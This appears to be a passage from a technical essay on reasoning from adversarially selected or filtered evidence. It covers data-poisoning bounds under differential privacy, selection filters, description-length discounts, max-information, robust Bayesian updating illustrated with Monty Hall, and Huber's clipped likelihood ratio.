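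Replacing k records can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to calculate how many replacements an attack needs. The adversary's loss measures how far the result is from its target, for example as the squared distance between the learned model and the one the adversary wants. Reducing the expected loss by a factor of τ takes at least ln(τ)/ε replacements. At ε = 0.1, cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24.

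This holds even if the adversary knows the full data and the learning procedure, as long as they can't see the random noise in advance. Ma and colleagues also attacked two standard private procedures. The attacks worked once the adversary could alter enough records, but they reduced the cost by less than the bound allows. A more common and weaker form of differential privacy lets the inequality fail by a small probability δ. Under that form, their bound no longer rules out an adversary bringing the cost to zero with a limited number of changes.

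Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, give a general method for turning an estimator that withstands altered data into a private one. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) shows that, when estimating a single number from n records, the lowest achievable error with privacy level ε is of the same order as the lowest achievable error when an adversary corrupts a fraction of about ln(n)/(nε) of the records.

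A short calculation suggests where this fraction comes from. If a private procedure fails with probability 1/n on n clean records, an adversary who changes k of them can raise that probability to at most e^(kε)/n. To make failure likely, the adversary must change about ln(n)/ε records, which is about nine out of 10,000 when ε = 1.

*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) applies the method of Hopkins and colleagues to Bayesian problems. Their results concern a fixed unknown quantity, but according to the paper, they also hold when the target is any fixed function of the data, such as the mean of the clean posterior.

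### A limit on the filter

A budget suits an adversary who can affect only a few observations. A filter may affect all of them, so it is more natural to limit how strongly it favours some over others. The filter ratio G measures this as the highest probability with which the adversary lets an observation through, divided by the lowest.

Suppose the adversary lets each observation x through with probability w(x), independently of the others, and the reasoner doesn't know how many were held back. Under hypothesis h, the probability that a shown observation is x is

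P(x | h) × w(x) / W(h)

where W(h) is the average probability of getting through if h is true. If the rule does not depend on which hypothesis is true, w(x) cancels in the likelihood ratio of F to T:

correct likelihood ratio = face-value likelihood ratio × W(T) / W(F)

W(T) and W(F) are both averages of w(x), so neither can be more than G times the other. The correct log-odds therefore differ from the face-value log-odds by at most log₂ G per shown observation. "Correct" here means correct given the filter and the shown data, not the full data.

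The difference comes close to log₂ G only if the hypotheses rarely produce the same results. Suppose one coin lands heads 1% of the time and the other 99%, and the adversary hides half of the tails. G is 2, so the bound is 1 bit per shown toss, and the correct adjustment is 0.98 bits.

If the rule depends on which hypothesis is true, w(x) no longer cancels. Each hypothesis has its own factor w(x)/W(h), which lies between 1/G and G, so the ratio of the two factors is at most G² and the bound doubles to 2 log₂ G. The adversary can nearly reach this bound with a result that is rare under both hypotheses, by letting it through G times as readily as any other result if F is true and 1/G times as readily if T is true.

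### Hiding half the tails

In this example, the coin is the 1/3 coin, and the adversary shows every head but hides some tails. Positive numbers indicate evidence for the 2/3 coin.

| Share of tails hidden | G | Average face value per shown toss | Correct average per shown toss | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | -0.33 bits | -0.33 bits | 0 bits |
| Half | 2 | 0 bits | -0.32 bits | 1 bit |
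| Three quarters | 4 | +0.33 bits | -0.25 bits | 2 bits |
| Nine tenths | 10 | +0.67 bits | -0.14 bits | 3.3 bits |

When the adversary hides half of the tails, heads and tails are equally common among the shown tosses, and a face-value reasoner stops learning. If the adversary hides more than half, the reasoner's belief shifts towards the wrong coin.

A reasoner who knows the filter keeps learning in every row. When half of the tails are hidden, the reasoner sees 2/3 of the tosses from the 1/3 coin and 5/6 of those from the 2/3 coin. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8 times the face value, an adjustment of 0.32 bits per toss, which is about a third of the 1-bit bound.

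A reasoner who knows only that G is at most 2 may be unable to tell the 1/3 coin from the 2/3 coin. In the shown tosses, the odds of heads to tails are the coin's own odds multiplied by w(heads)/w(tails), which can be anything from 1/2 to 2. The 1/3 coin has odds of 1/2 and the 2/3 coin has odds of 2, so a filter can bring either to even odds. If G is less than 2, the long-run share of heads is always less than half for the 1/3 coin and more than half for the 2/3 coin, so that share identifies the coin even if the reasoner doesn't know the filter.

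Survey statisticians use the same idea to estimate a population average from a sample with unknown selection probabilities. In *Interval estimation of population means*, Aronow and Lee (2013) assume only that these probabilities lie between two stated values, and calculate the range of possible averages. They applied the method to needles collected by a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven. In the coin example, if the filter ratio is at most 2 and half the sample is heads, the method gives a range of 1/3 to 2/3 for the true share of heads.

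The filter bounds assume that the adversary decides separately whether to show each observation. An adversary who picks 70 heads and 30 tails from 2,000 tosses of the 1/3 coin shows about 10.5% of the heads and 2.25% of the tails, a ratio of 4.7. If an independent filter with this ratio had produced the sample, the sample would provide about 23 bits of evidence for the 1/3 coin. But if the adversary would have shown the same mix with either coin, the sample provides no evidence, and a reasoner who infers a filter from these percentages would be far too confident.

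### When the filter lies between two known functions

The reasoner may know more about a filter than its ratio. Bayarri and Berger (1998), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis of Selection Models*, assume that w(x) lies between two known functions and compute the range of posteriors this allows. In their example, a journal publishes every result significant at the 0.05 level, none that fails to reach the 0.1 level, and those in between only if the editors find them exceptionally important. A reader knows both levels but not which of the in-between results the editors would accept.

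With n shown observations, the likelihood of h is the face-value likelihood divided by W(h)^n. The filter's effect therefore compounds with each observation, and Bayarri and Berger point out that in large samples the filter can matter considerably more than the prior.

They illustrate this with measurements that follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. The data contain only measurements above a cutoff, and these average 2. The reasoner knows that the cutoff lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Because the filter removes every measurement below the cutoff, G is infinite and the bound of log₂ G is useless. The table gives two ranges for the posterior mean.

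| Shown observations | Range from simple bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 to 1.71 | 1.00 to 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.61 to 1.68 | 0.89 to 1.33 |
| 50 | 0.42 to 1.98 | 0.82 to 1.22 |

The simple bounds let W(h) to the power n take any value between its limits, separately for each hypothesis. This is like allowing the adversary a different cutoff for every possible mean, and the range eventually widens as data accumulate. The exact range, which requires the same filter for all hypotheses, narrows only to a width of 0.4. Exponential measurements that pass a cutoff exceed it, on average, by the mean of the original measurements. In a large sample the estimate is therefore 2 minus the cutoff, and the cutoff could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2.

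Bayarri and Berger focus on filters that never favour a smaller value over a larger one. To find exact ranges, they prove that the most extreme of these filters have a simple form. For the posterior mean, an extreme filter follows one of the two known functions up to some point and then the other, possibly with a flat stretch in between. A computer therefore has to search over only one or two numbers.

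In another of their examples, larger values are more likely to be recorded, roughly in proportion to their size, and the reasoner knows this relation to within 20% either way. After ten observations, a certain interval for the mean has a posterior probability of 71% if the relation is exactly proportional, and between 65% and 76% across all the permitted filters. A bound based only on the ratio of the limits, 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, would have allowed the odds between two hypotheses to change by a factor of up to 1.5^10, or about 58.

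### Evidence per observation and distortion per observation

Both the evidence and the filter's distortion grow in proportion to the number of observations. If each unfiltered observation provides an average of D bits of evidence for the truth and an adversary can remove at most d bits per observation, n observations leave at least n(D - d) bits on average. If D is greater than d, the reasoner is sure to learn the truth eventually. Otherwise, more data may not help. If the adversary can in fact remove more than D bits per observation, more data will make a reasoner who takes it at face value more confident in the wrong answer.

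With a replacement budget, d is 2εM. For the 1/3 coin, D is 1/3 and M is 1, which gives the threshold of one sixth. For the earlier 49% coin, with 51% as the rival hypothesis, the threshold is only 1%, because the evidence from heads and the evidence from tails nearly cancel.

A fixed budget, such as 20 false records, matters less as the data grow. Twenty replacements move the coin's log-odds by at most 40 bits, which is enough to reverse the evidence from 60 tosses but is small compared with the 666 bits from 2,000. The reasoner therefore needs to know whether the adversary could have altered more records in a larger dataset.

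Doubt about the prior also fades with more data, because the prior enters the calculation only once, unlike the filter, which enters with every observation. DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, let the prior vary between two limits and prove that the resulting range of posterior averages shrinks in proportion to the posterior standard deviation.

A reasoner who relies on a cautious bound will stop learning too early. Suppose the adversary hides tails of the 1/3 coin up to the limit that G allows, and the reasoner allows for an error of log₂ G per shown toss. Once G reaches about 1.19, when the adversary hides only 16% of the tails, the reasoner can no longer favour either coin, even though the share of heads among the shown tosses identifies the coin for any G below 2.

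Knowing more about how the selection works can narrow the range. In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) allow selection to depend to any degree on recorded characteristics, such as a person's age, and limit only the variation in selection that these characteristics don't explain. For example, if a survey reaches ten times as many old people as young people, the reasoner can correct for age and needs a limit only on the selection among people of the same age. The researchers tested the approach by predicting mental health scores from survey data and by predicting how long patients stay in intensive care.

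Assuming a shape for the population's distribution can also narrow the range for its average. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) adds such an assumption, for example symmetry, to Aronow and Lee's method. The assumption rules out some of the populations that could have produced the sample, but the narrower range is only as reliable as the assumed shape.

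## Discounting evidence for the number of reports that could have been chosen

An adversary who may show any 100 of 2,000 tosses has more freedom than one who must show 100 in a row. The cherry-picking post suggests subtracting this freedom from the evidence. It conjectures that, even when an adversary supplied the data, the reasoner should raise the log-odds of a hypothesis by at least

log-likelihood ratio - description length - a constant

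The description length is the number of bits needed to specify which data the adversary chose to show. Listing a hundred scattered tosses takes more bits than saying "tosses 301 to 400". The post doesn't prove the conjecture. Part of it can be proved for any adversary, but the rest holds only for some.

### Counting the possible reports

Suppose the adversary must show one of N parts of the full data, and the reasoner knows in advance what the N parts are. Let T be the true hypothesis and F a false one. By the earlier 1/k bound, for any one part, the face-value likelihood ratio in favour of F reaches N × k with probability at most 1/(N × k). There are N parts, so the probability that at least one of them reaches N × k is at most 1/k.

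A reasoner who subtracts log₂ N bits from the face value will therefore have m or more bits of evidence for F with probability at most 2^-m. This holds whatever the adversary wants and however they choose, even if they know which hypothesis is true. But the data shown must be real, because an adversary who can turn tails into heads can make every part favour F.

In the coin example, there are about 2^568 ways to choose 100 tosses from 2,000. The discount is therefore 568 bits, which more than cancels the 40 bits from a sample with 70 heads. It would also cancel the 100 bits from a sample with 100 heads. This is correct, because an adversary with 2,000 tosses of the 1/3 coin can almost always find 100 heads.

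If the adversary must show 100 consecutive tosses, only 1,901 reports are possible, so the discount is 10.9 bits and about 29 bits remain. The chance that 2,000 tosses of the 1/3 coin contain any such run with at least 70 heads is less than one in 580 million.

Counting also works for normally distributed measurements, where the budget bounds of the last section fail. Suppose the adversary may hide at most one of 100 such measurements. The adversary can choose from only 101 reports, so a discount of 6.7 bits is enough.

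### Reports with unequal code lengths

The discount can differ between reports. Suppose the reasoner gives each part of the data a code word made of 0s and 1s, so that no code word is the beginning of another. A sequence of 0s and 1s produced by tossing a fair coin begins with a particular code word of length ℓ with probability 2^-ℓ. It can't begin with two different code words, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.

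If the reasoner subtracts ℓ bits for a part whose code word has length ℓ, the discounted ratio of that part reaches k with probability at most 2^-ℓ / k. These probabilities again sum to at most 1/k.

For example, the reasoner could give the first 100 tosses a one-bit code word and use 12-bit code words for the other 1,900 runs. A sample with 70 heads would then keep 39 bits of evidence if it came from the first 100 tosses and 28 bits otherwise. The reasoner has to choose the code before seeing the report, because otherwise they could give the shortest code word to whatever the adversary shows.

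A code can even cover an adversary who may keep tossing forever. The reasoner can write the number of the run's first toss in binary and put zeros in front, one fewer than the number has digits. The zeros show how long the number is, so no code word is the beginning of another. A run that starts at toss 1,000 has a 19-bit code word, so the reasoner subtracts 19 bits from the run's 40 bits of evidence, leaving 21.

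The conjecture refers to the shortest description of any kind, usually defined as the shortest computer program that produces the thing described. Kraft's inequality applies here too if no program is the beginning of another. Changing the programming language changes the lengths by at most a constant, which is why the conjecture includes a constant. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) considers codes for the data themselves and finds that the universal code gives valid evidence but can't be computed. A reasoner can still use the shortest description they find. If it is longer than necessary, the discount will be larger than necessary, which is always safe.

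### When the discounted evidence is a lower bound

Counting the reports that could have been chosen gives an upper bound on how often a false hypothesis looks well supported. The conjecture that the reasoner should raise the odds by at least the discounted amount is a stronger claim.

Let F now be the hypothesis that the report favours, which may be true or false, and let T be its rival. Let c be the probability that the adversary would show this part of the data if F were true and the part had come out as it did. The probability of the report under F is then P(x | F) × c. Under T it is at most P(x | T), because the adversary can't show x unless the data contain it. Therefore

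correct log-likelihood ratio ≥ face-value log-likelihood ratio - log₂(1/c)

The conjecture holds if log₂(1/c) is no larger than the description length, but c can be zero. Suppose an adversary who wants to mislead the reasoner shows the run with the most heads if the coin is the 1/3 coin, and shows nothing if it is the 2/3 coin. A run with 70 heads then proves that the coin is the 1/3 coin, even though the discounted evidence favors the 2/3 coin by 29 bits. The counting bound still holds because this adversary would very rarely find such a run.

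A reasoner may find it easier to judge whether the adversary would have shown something at least as convincing. Let q be the probability that the report's discounted likelihood ratio reaches k if F is true. If T is true, this probability is at most 1/k. A ratio that reaches k therefore favors F over T by a factor of at least q × k.

Suppose the adversary always shows the run of 100 tosses with the most heads. If the coin is the 2/3 coin, that run has at least 70 heads more than 99% of the time. A reasoner who learns only that the run has at least 70 heads can therefore count this as at least about 29 bits of evidence for the 2/3 coin.

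Negative discounted evidence doesn't support the rival hypothesis. The free choice of 100 tosses leaves 40 - 568 = -528 bits for the 2/3 coin, but this isn't evidence for the 1/3 coin. An e-value against a hypothesis is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. The discounted likelihood ratio is one example. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains that a small e-value need not support the hypothesis, because it can come from a badly designed bet. A bet that returns exactly the stake whatever the data are has an e-value of 1.

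A large e-value may also fail to support any particular alternative. Chugg and colleagues give the example of random number generators whose output an ordinary zip program can compress. By Kraft's inequality, the program would save 40 bits on fair coin flips with probability at most 2^-40. Such a saving is strong evidence that the output isn't random, but nobody would conclude that it came from the odd distribution implied by the program's code lengths.

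### What the discount costs

The discount can cancel out good evidence. A seller who shows the better of two tosses has two possible reports in each round, so the discount is one bit. A head then counts for 0 bits and a tail for -2, so evidence for the 2/3 coin can never accumulate, even if the seller has that coin. In that case, a buyer who models the seller correctly would gain an average of 0.38 bits per round, or about 137 bits in 360 rounds.

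The buyer can avoid most of this loss without knowing how the seller chooses. Counting is wasteful because it adds the two tosses' chances of misleading the buyer, although both tosses often land heads together. With the 1/3 coin, at least one toss is a head with probability 5/9, so the larger of the two likelihood ratios has an average of

5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 4/3

The ratio for the toss the seller shows can't exceed the larger one, so dividing by 4/3 brings the average down to at most 1. This is enough, because a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach k at most 1/k of the time. The discount falls from 1 bit to 0.42 bits, so a head counts for 0.58 bits and a tail for -1.42 bits. If the seller has the 2/3 coin, the buyer now gains 0.36 bits per round, or about 131 bits in 360 rounds.

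This calculation is easy for two tosses but often impossible for a long search through real data. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) instead propose running the whole search, including the choice of what to report, on data where the effect is known to be absent, and counting how often it still produces a convincing result. They are concerned with generative AI, which makes it easy to produce convincing results and to try many analyses.

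In their running example, a result looks convincing with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 1/50 if it is false. That is a likelihood ratio of 45, or 5.5 bits. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, a false claim yields a convincing result with probability

1 - (49/50)^20 = 0.33

If the probability for a true claim stays at 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.7, or 1.4 bits. Subtracting log₂ 20 would leave 1.2 bits, so simple counting is only slightly too strict here. But to run the experiment, the reasoner needs to know the search procedure, and an adversary has little reason to reveal it.

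### Max-information

Counting the possible reports gives the same discount whether the adversary has seen all the data or only a blurred summary. The theory of adaptive data analysis distinguishes these cases by measuring how much the choice of report depends on the data. It was developed for analysts who use the same data to choose a question and to answer it. Most of these analysts are honest, but *Tacet* (2026), which describes a programming language for tracking statistical validity, points out that a p-value that ignores selection is invalid whatever the analyst intended.

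Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from the same counting argument. If the earlier steps of an analysis pass on only k bits, they can make a bad result in the next step at most 2^k times as likely. Dwork and colleagues then define the max-information between the full data and the choice as the smallest k for which

P(full data | choice) ≤ 2^k × P(full data)

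for every possible dataset and every choice. Max-information of k bits also makes any bad event at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the choice had nothing to do with the data. A reasoner who knows this limit can subtract k bits instead of log₂ N.

Suppose the seller shows the head only three times out of four when the two tosses differ, and picks a toss at random when they match. Each toss has an overall chance of 1/2 of being shown, and the results of the tosses can raise this to at most 3/4. The max-information is therefore log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a seller who always shows the head.

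Rare choices can make max-information very large. If the adversary has two options and picks one of them for only one dataset in a million, that choice reveals about 20 bits. Dwork and colleagues therefore also define an approximate version, which allows an additional failure probability β. For a choice among N reports, approximate max-information is at most log₂(N/β). With 1,901 runs and a β of one in a million, that is 30.8 bits, much worse than the 10.9 bits from counting.

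The approximate version of max-information is more useful when an analysis has several steps, because the bits and the failure probabilities of the steps add up. Differential privacy also limits approximate max-information. Suppose the adversary sees 10,000 independent records only through a procedure with privacy level ε = 0.01. The simplest bound on the max-information is 144 bits, but a sharper bound gives 4.6 bits if the failure probability β is one in a million.

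Dwork and colleagues use this to let analysts test many ideas on one reserved dataset, called a holdout set. The analyst works on separate training data and submits each finding to an algorithm that checks it against the holdout set. If the two datasets give roughly the same result, the algorithm returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, it returns the holdout result with added noise and counts one failure toward a fixed limit. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few findings fail the check.

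This kind of protection has to be in place before the adversary sees the data. It would suit a regulator who holds the trial data and lets a company query them, but not one who receives a report from a company that already has all the data.

### Mutual information and selection bias

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study an analyst who calculates many estimates and reports one. They bound the average error this choice introduces.

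Suppose each estimate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let Δ be the average error of one particular estimate in the cases where the analyst reports it. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). Averaged over the analyst's choices, these divergences add up to no more than I, the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. The average of Δ² is therefore at most 2σ²I, so

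average error ≤ σ × √(2I)

with I in natural logarithms. If the analyst reports the largest of 50 independent estimates whose true values are all zero, I is ln 50. The bound is 2.8σ, and the actual average error is about 2.25σ. The two get relatively closer as the number of estimates grows.

The bound is much smaller if one estimate clearly stands out, because the analyst would choose it in almost any sample. It can be zero even when the choice depends heavily on the data. Suppose an analyst measures many normally distributed biological markers, picks the one that varies most and reports its average. The choice introduces no bias, because the sample average and variance of normal data are independent. *The random analyst* (2026) makes the general point that selection does harm when it depends on the same chance fluctuations that affect the reported result.

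But a small average error doesn't rule out rare large errors. Dwork and colleagues note that one bit of mutual information can raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event to about 1 in 80. This can happen if the adversary usually chooses blindly but occasionally searches through an enormous number of reports. One bit of max-information could at most double the probability. Max-information is therefore the safer measure for a reasoner worried about 40 bits of evidence for a false hypothesis.

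Russo and Zou show that max-information can greatly overstate the bias from choosing which estimate to report. In their example, an analyst reports the largest of many estimates, only one of which has a true value above zero. As that value grows, the analyst picks that estimate more reliably, and both the bias and the mutual information fall. But the max-information rises without limit, because the remaining mistakes become rarer and each one reveals more about the data.

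Banerjee (2026), in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, extends the approach to confidence intervals when nobody can write down the selection rule, for example because the software is proprietary. If an interval for a question chosen in advance misses the truth with probability at most α, then after selection it misses with probability at most

α + √(I/2)

where I is now the mutual information between the choice and the data used for the interval. If the analyst chooses the question using separate data, I is zero and selection costs nothing.

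Banerjee simulated 400 observations of 50 quantities whose true averages were all zero. When the analyst picked the quantity with the largest sample average and calculated an ordinary 95% interval from the same data, the interval contained zero only 28% of the time. When the analyst picked the quantity using half of the data and calculated the interval from the other half, it contained zero 95% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation five times the standard error of the averages before the analyst picked raised the rate from 28% to 93%.

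The bound is too loose to explain these results. For the analyst who picks the largest average, √(I/2) is about 1.4, which already exceeds any possible probability. Counting the possible reports gives a tighter bound if the reasoner can demand stronger evidence. With 99.9% intervals, the chance that any of the 50 misses is at most 5%, whichever one the analyst reports. Wider intervals don't help with Banerjee's bound, because they reduce α but leave √(I/2) unchanged. The only way to reduce that term is to limit what the analyst learns from the data before choosing.

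## Updating when only a range of adversaries is known

A reasoner who doesn't know the adversary's selection rule may still know which rules are possible. They can then compute a posterior for each rule and keep the whole set. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. They usually apply it to a set of priors but can also apply it to a set of selection rules, as Bayarri and Berger did for journals with unknown editorial habits. If the lowest and highest posteriors lead to the same decision, the reasoner doesn't need to know which rule the adversary uses. Otherwise, they can report the range or choose the action with the best worst-case result.

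### Monty Hall with a host of unknown bias

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other two doors without revealing the car, so he has a choice only if the car is behind door 1. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case.

Suppose the host opens door 3. He does this with probability q if the car is behind door 1, and with certainty if it is behind door 2. Bayes' rule gives

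chance of door 2 = 1/(1 + q)

chance of door 1 = q/(1 + q)

The chance that the car is behind door 2 is between 1/2 and 1, so switching is never worse than staying. A contestant who always switches wins two thirds of the games with any host, because switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong. Updating at face value on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3 gives each closed door a chance of 1/2, which is right only if q is 1.

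The range depends on which hosts the reasoner considers possible. If the host may also refuse to open a door, and opens door 3 with probability r when the car is behind door 2, then the chance that the car is behind door 1 is q/(q + r). This can be anything from 0 to 1, so the contestant no longer has a reason to switch.

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, propose reporting ranges of likelihood ratios in historical case studies. In their invented example, a researcher asks whether elites or weak institutions caused a democracy to break down, and nine of twelve pieces of evidence point to elites. The elite hypothesis implies that the share of available evidence pointing to elites is more than half, and the rival hypothesis implies that it is at most half. If all shares consistent with each hypothesis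 get equal weight, the likelihood ratio is 20.67 in favour of elites. A critic who can choose any weights for the shares under the rival hypothesis can lower the ratio no further than 2.73.

Under their decision rule, the researcher dismisses the rival if the first figure is at least 20 and the second is above 1. But both figures rest on the assumption that the researcher was equally likely to find either kind of evidence. If evidence against elites was only 1% harder to find, the first figure drops from 20.67 to 20, the lowest value at which the researcher still dismisses the rival. The decision is this sensitive because the first figure was barely above the threshold. If the researcher counts one especially revealing memo as ten pieces of evidence, the decision holds until evidence for elites is 2.33 times as easy to find as evidence against them.

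### Dilation

Before the host opens a door, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is 1/3 with any host. After he opens door 3, the chance lies between 0 and 1/2. If he opens door 2 instead, it is (1 - q)/(2 - q), which has the same range. The contestant therefore knows in advance that a precise probability will turn into a wide range whichever door he opens, an effect called dilation.

Dilation is a common objection to imprecise probability, the view that a rational belief can be a set of probabilities. Free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision for someone with a single prior, but it can for a reasoner who judges each action by its worst case. Suppose a ticket costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if the car is behind door 1. Before the host opens a door, the ticket is worth 33.3 cents with any host, so the reasoner buys it. After he opens either door, the ticket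 is worth nothing in the worst case, so the reasoner declines it. The reasoner would therefore pay up to 3 cents not to see behind the door.

One argument for the wide range is that the same open door supports different conclusions with different hosts. A host with q = 0 opens door 3 only when he has to, so an open door 3 proves that the car isn't behind door 1. If he opens door 2 instead, the chance of door 1 rises to 1/2. No single host can bring the chance of door 1 to zero whichever door he opens, because each host's two possible posteriors still average to 1/3 when weighted by how often he opens each door. The range also narrows if the contestant can watch many games. When the contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 3 in a share (1 + q)/3 of the games, so the contestant can work out q from the long-run share.

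A contestant who wants a single probability instead of a range can put a prior on q. With any prior that averages 1/2, the probability of door 1 stays at 1/3 whichever door the host opens. But the contestant needs a reason to think the host has no preference on average.

The ticket example also depends on the reasoner recalculating the worst case after the door opens. A reasoner who chooses a complete plan in advance can decide to buy the ticket whichever door opens, and this gains 3.3 cents on average with every host. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) points out that the best plan in this sense may not come from conditioning. In Monty Hall, the best plan is to always switch. Conditioning on the open door without modelling the host makes the contestant choose between the two closed doors at random.

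Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced on LessWrong in 2020, builds advance planning into the update. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the reasoner chooses the plan with the best worst case. After an observation, the reasoner updates each distribution but also records how probable that distribution made the observation and the expected gain in the cases that the observation ruled out. Suppose the contestant sees door 3 open and would have bought the ticket if door 2 had opened. When both cases are counted, buying now gains an average of 3.3 cents with every host, while declining loses an average of 10 cents if q is 1, so the contestant buys, as planned. The drawback is that the update depends on what the reasoner wants and on what they would have done in situations that never arose.

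### Treating the host as an opponent

A plan can also specify what to believe after each report. In *Robust Probability Updating*, Thijs van Ommen, Wouter Koolen, Thijs Feenstra and Peter Grünwald treat updating as a game between a host and a reasoner. The host sees the true state, which comes from a known distribution, and sends a truthful report. The reasoner responds with a probability for each state and receives a penalty, such as log loss, that the host tries to maximize.

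For Monty Hall with log loss, the best response is to give door 1 probability 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3. The penalty is 1.58 bits if the car is behind door 1 and 0.58 bits if it isn't, which averages 0.92 bits however the host chooses which door to open. A reasoner who assumes that the host always opens door 3 when he can would average 0.67 bits if that assumption is correct. But if the host opened door 2, this reasoner would give door 1 probability 0, and the penalty would be infinite if the car was there.

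For log loss, the host's worst-case strategy gives each state the same posterior probability after every report that includes it. Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition reverse coarsening at random. It is ordinary coarsening at random with the roles of states and reports swapped.

The condition is enough. If the reasoner answers with these probabilities, the penalty for each state is the same whichever report the host sends, so no host can increase it. The reasoner also can't do better against the host's worst strategy, because these are the correct posteriors for that strategy. If the strategy never uses some report, the probabilities of the states in that report must add up to at most 1, so the reasoner can give each of those states at least its usual probability if the report arrives anyway.

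In the earlier example of a die with the reports "1 to 4" and "3 to 6", both reports include 3 and 4. The condition therefore keeps 3 and 4 at their prior probability of 1/6 each, which leaves 1/3 for each of the other two numbers in the report. These probabilities match the earlier answer for a reporter who chooses at random, and they are also the safest if nobody knows how the reporter chooses.

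The safest probabilities can change with the penalty, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that beliefs shouldn't depend on how they are scored. Suppose there are four doors, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the host reports either "1 or 2" or "2, 3 or 4". With log loss, door 2 stays at 1/3 after either report. With a squared-error penalty, it gets about 0.38 after the first report and 0.28 after the second.

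However, van Ommen and colleagues prove that the host's worst-case strategy is the same for a wide range of penalties if every report leaves only two states possible, as in Monty Hall. The log-loss probabilities also give the best guaranteed growth rate to a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests everything, whatever the payoffs.

Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that few senders try to be as uninformative as possible. A company, for example, usually wants to look good. Their guarantee covers such a company too, but a reasoner who knows what the company wants can often do better by modelling it.

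### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

The host has to tell the truth, but some adversaries can replace observations. In 1965, Peter Huber found the test with the best worst-case performance against such an adversary. He used the standard contamination model, in which each hypothesis becomes a set of distributions, one for each thing the adversary might do. He identified the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart, and proved that the best test for this pair is also the best worst-case test for the two sets. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2022) describes later work that reached the same conclusion under other limits on the adversary.

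The likelihood ratio for the hardest pair to tell apart is the ordinary likelihood ratio with a ceiling and a floor. An adversary does the most damage with observations that strongly favour the false hypothesis. In the hardest pair, the adversary adds these observations until their likelihood ratio falls to the ceiling, so the test never gives them a ratio above it.

In the earlier measurement example, the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is either 0 or 1. If the contamination fraction is 5%, no measurement counts for more than 1.37 bits in either direction. If it is 1%, the limit is 2.28 bits. An altered measurement of 78, about 112 bits at face value, then counts for no more than an ordinary high reading. At a contamination fraction of about 28%, the limit reaches zero and the reasoner can't learn anything.

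A coin toss has only two possible results, so the clipping affects both. With a contamination fraction of ε, the 1/3 coin can show heads with probability as high as (1 + 2ε)/3, and the 2/3 coin with probability as low as (2 - 2ε)/3. These two distributions are the hardest pair to tell apart.

| Contamination fraction | What each toss counts for | Average evidence for the truth, worst case | Tosses needed for 40 bits, worst case |
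|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.33 bits | 120 |
| 5% | 0.79 bits | 0.21 bits | 190 |
| 10% | 0.58 bits | 0.12 bits | 340 |
| 20% | 0.19 bits | 0.01 bits | 3,100 |
| 25% | 0 bits | 0 bits | No number is enough |

The last row is the threshold of 1/4 found earlier, where both coins can look fair.

An unknown filter can have the same effect. As shown earlier, the two coins can produce the same data after filtering if the filter may let heads through anywhere from half as often to twice as often as tails. The same is true of any other range that spans a factor of four, such as 1 to 4 times as often.

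Below these limits, the clipped ratio keeps the 1/k guarantee. Suppose the contamination fraction is 10% and the coin is the 1/3 coin, so each toss shows heads with probability at most 0.4. A head has a clipped ratio of 1.5 and a tail has a ratio of 1/1.5. The average is therefore at most

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1

This means the product of the ratios reaches k with probability at most 1/k. A sample of 70 heads and 30 tails provides 23.4 bits of evidence instead of 40, but the reasoner can rely on them whatever the adversary does with the tenth of the tosses they control.

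### An adversary who adapts

The guarantee holds even if the adversary treats some tosses differently from others. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who sees the past observations before choosing the distribution of the next one. The adversary must choose this distribution from a set that depends on which hypothesis is true. The reasoner knows both sets and can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

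If the sets are convex and don't overlap, the reasoner can make both kinds of error as rare as they like with enough observations. The number needed depends on the smallest KL divergence between a distribution in one set and one in the other. For the coins with 10% contamination, the closest distributions have heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and their divergence is 0.12 bits. The last column of the table above therefore also applies to an adversary who adapts.

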